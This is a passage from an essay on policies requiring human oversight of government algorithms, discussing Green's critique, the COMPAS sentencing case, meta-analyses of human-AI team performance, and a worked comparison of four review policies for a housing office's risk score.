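### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on the subject. Green, who also ran the online experiments with Chen described earlier, argues that permitting an algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it makes sense only if people can recognise bad outputs and override them well. He reads most of the evidence as showing that they can't. In his view, the condition then reassures the public without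 removing the danger, and agencies adopt tools that they should have repaired or rejected.

Human review is difficult partly because agencies usually buy an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This is a strong argument against relying on review to catch model errors. It applies less to faults, because Dana doesn't have to forecast better than the model to see that a shelter stay is missing.

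Green's main legal example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that must not change any.

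He also argues that oversight policies shift blame onto the people with the least control over the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. But the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen a system that nearly always needed correcting.

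Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the tool is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy tool could make routine decisions mostly by itself, and people would decide alone when the tool is untrustworthy and the decision needs discretion. If the agency wants people to make decisions with the tool's help, it would have to test people and tool together, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The tests would have to show both that the tool improves decisions and that people can oversee it. The agency would then publish its case, and could use the tool only after public review and approval.

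Requiring both results is sensible, because a good tool can improve the average decision even if reviewers miss every fault. But a laboratory test can't cover everything that goes wrong later, such as the failed live queries in Allegheny County.

### What reviewers know that the model doesn't

The usual reply to Green is that people have information and discretion that a model lacks. He acknowledges much of this, noting that public agencies pursue conflicting goals, that a fixed formula can't adapt to circumstances its designers never considered, and that the Allegheny workers overrode many wrong scores. In the Colorado trial, deciding by the score alone would have meant ignoring the new allegation that prompted the call.

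But people can have useful information and use it badly, as most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic court did. They may also use their discretion to pursue goals the organisation does not share. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* illustrates this with a standard machine learning data set, where reviewers could have a significant impact even when allowed only a few corrections. Whether that impact is welcome depends on whose goals are better. It does harm if a caseworker quietly favours certain families, but it may do good if the caseworker is resisting an unlawful policy.

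The reply is therefore strongest for jobs like the hotline, where staff routinely learn important facts that never reach the model. It is a much weaker argument for a general rule that a person must approve every score. Laux and Ruschemeier take a position between Green's and current law. They would keep human oversight but ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

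### People and AI compared with the better of the two

If people and algorithms had complementary strengths, one might expect them to do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in units of standard deviations to compare tasks with different scales.

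| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better to use either AI or people alone, whichever was stronger. In the last two rows, the combination did worse than AI alone where AI was stronger, but better than people alone where people were stronger. In one set of experiments on detecting fake hotel reviews, AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of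 the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer.

The same team has since built a system in which AI agents find and analyse new experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report a similar pattern for generative AI, such as chatbots. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves. The update shows that the pattern isn't limited to older AI, but it adds no direct evidence about risk scores because the researchers excluded simple predictive models.

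Neither average shows whether people catch rare faults. Suppose two offices each decide 10,000 cases, and in each office a fault makes 100 recommendations wrong while the rest are right. Reviewers in the first office catch 80 of the wrong recommendations but also overturn 198 correct ones. Reviewers in the second catch none and overturn 118 correct ones. Both offices make 218 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if they had always followed the score. The two offices would look the same in a meta-analysis of overall accuracy, although reviewers in the first are much better at catching faults.

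The table's rows compare average ability over a whole task, so faults don't belong in the third row, even though a caseworker with the family's file can do better than a score calculated with half of it missing. Dana's tool is usually better than she is, which gives her good reason to defer to it, and she doesn't know in advance which scores are faulty.

The experiments may also have tested the wrong way of combining people and AI. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to show a benefit. In the newer analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though the researchers call this finding exploratory. For the housing office, dividing the work could mean that software compares the inputs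 with the databases while Dana concentrates on what the caller tells her.

### Four policies

Lawmakers could require a person to review every score, require proof that the review works, let the score decide and allow appeals, or ban the score. The thousand cases from earlier allow a rough comparison. The score is wrong in 50 of them. Reviewers catch 60% of those errors but also overturn 20% of the correct recommendations. Without a score, reviewers would be wrong in a quarter of cases.

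| Policy | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory review | 210 |
| Tested review | 50 or fewer, if the score may decide alone when reviewers fail the test |
| Full automation with appeal | 46, if 20 of the 50 people with wrong decisions appeal, and 40 others |
| Not using the score | 250 |

*Mandatory review* is easy to write into law and gives the person concerned somebody to talk to, but in this example it is much worse than following the score. Its supporters could still defend it as protection against a fault that spoils many scores at once. If a bad update made 60% of recommendations wrong, the same reviewers would reduce wrong decisions from 60% to 32%. But when the software is working normally, they raise them from 5% to 21%, so mandatory review would reduce errors overall only if the software were broken more than about a third of the time. A daily check of the inputs would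 catch many such failures with less effort.

*Full automation with appeal* does better here because people who receive wrong decisions are more likely to appeal. A third of the 60 appeals concern real errors, so the same reviewers correct 12 and wrongly overturn only 8. The advantage disappears if the people harmed don't appeal. If only five of them did, along with the same 40 others, there would be 55 wrong decisions. Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that the harm may be done before they get one. The Marshes would not know that a leaflet was the wrong response, and a child whom the Allegheny hotline failed to protect could hardly appeal. This policy suits decisions that people hear about, can recognise as wrong and can safely have corrected later. UK law now allows it for many significant decisions, whereas the GDPR allows it only under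 the exceptions in Article 22.

*Not using the score* is the right choice if the tool is poor, serves an unjust purpose, or can't measure most of what the decision depends on. Otherwise it leaves people to make their own mistakes, which may be more numerous and harder to find. In the example, a strict version of Green's rule would forbid the score because the reviewers fail the second half of his test, and wrong decisions would rise from 210 to 250.

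*Tested review* therefore depends on what an agency does after a failed test. The agency should compare its reviewers with the score alone and with unaided staff, then change the arrangement that does worst. For example, it might let reviewers add visits but not cancel them, or limit review to cases in which the caller reports something new. Where the law forbids full automation, the agency may have to keep an imperfect review while it improves the screen or gives staff more time.

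Such a rule would require agencies to publish the catch rate and the false override rate, with margins of error and separate figures for scores that are too high and too low. They would have to repeat the test after any major change to the software or the staff's working conditions. Small agencies could pool their results, since few handle enough cases to plant a hundred errors in each direction. The rule would also have to require independent recalculation of the scores, because even reviewers who do well on planted errors can't catch a fault like OxRec's from a client's file.
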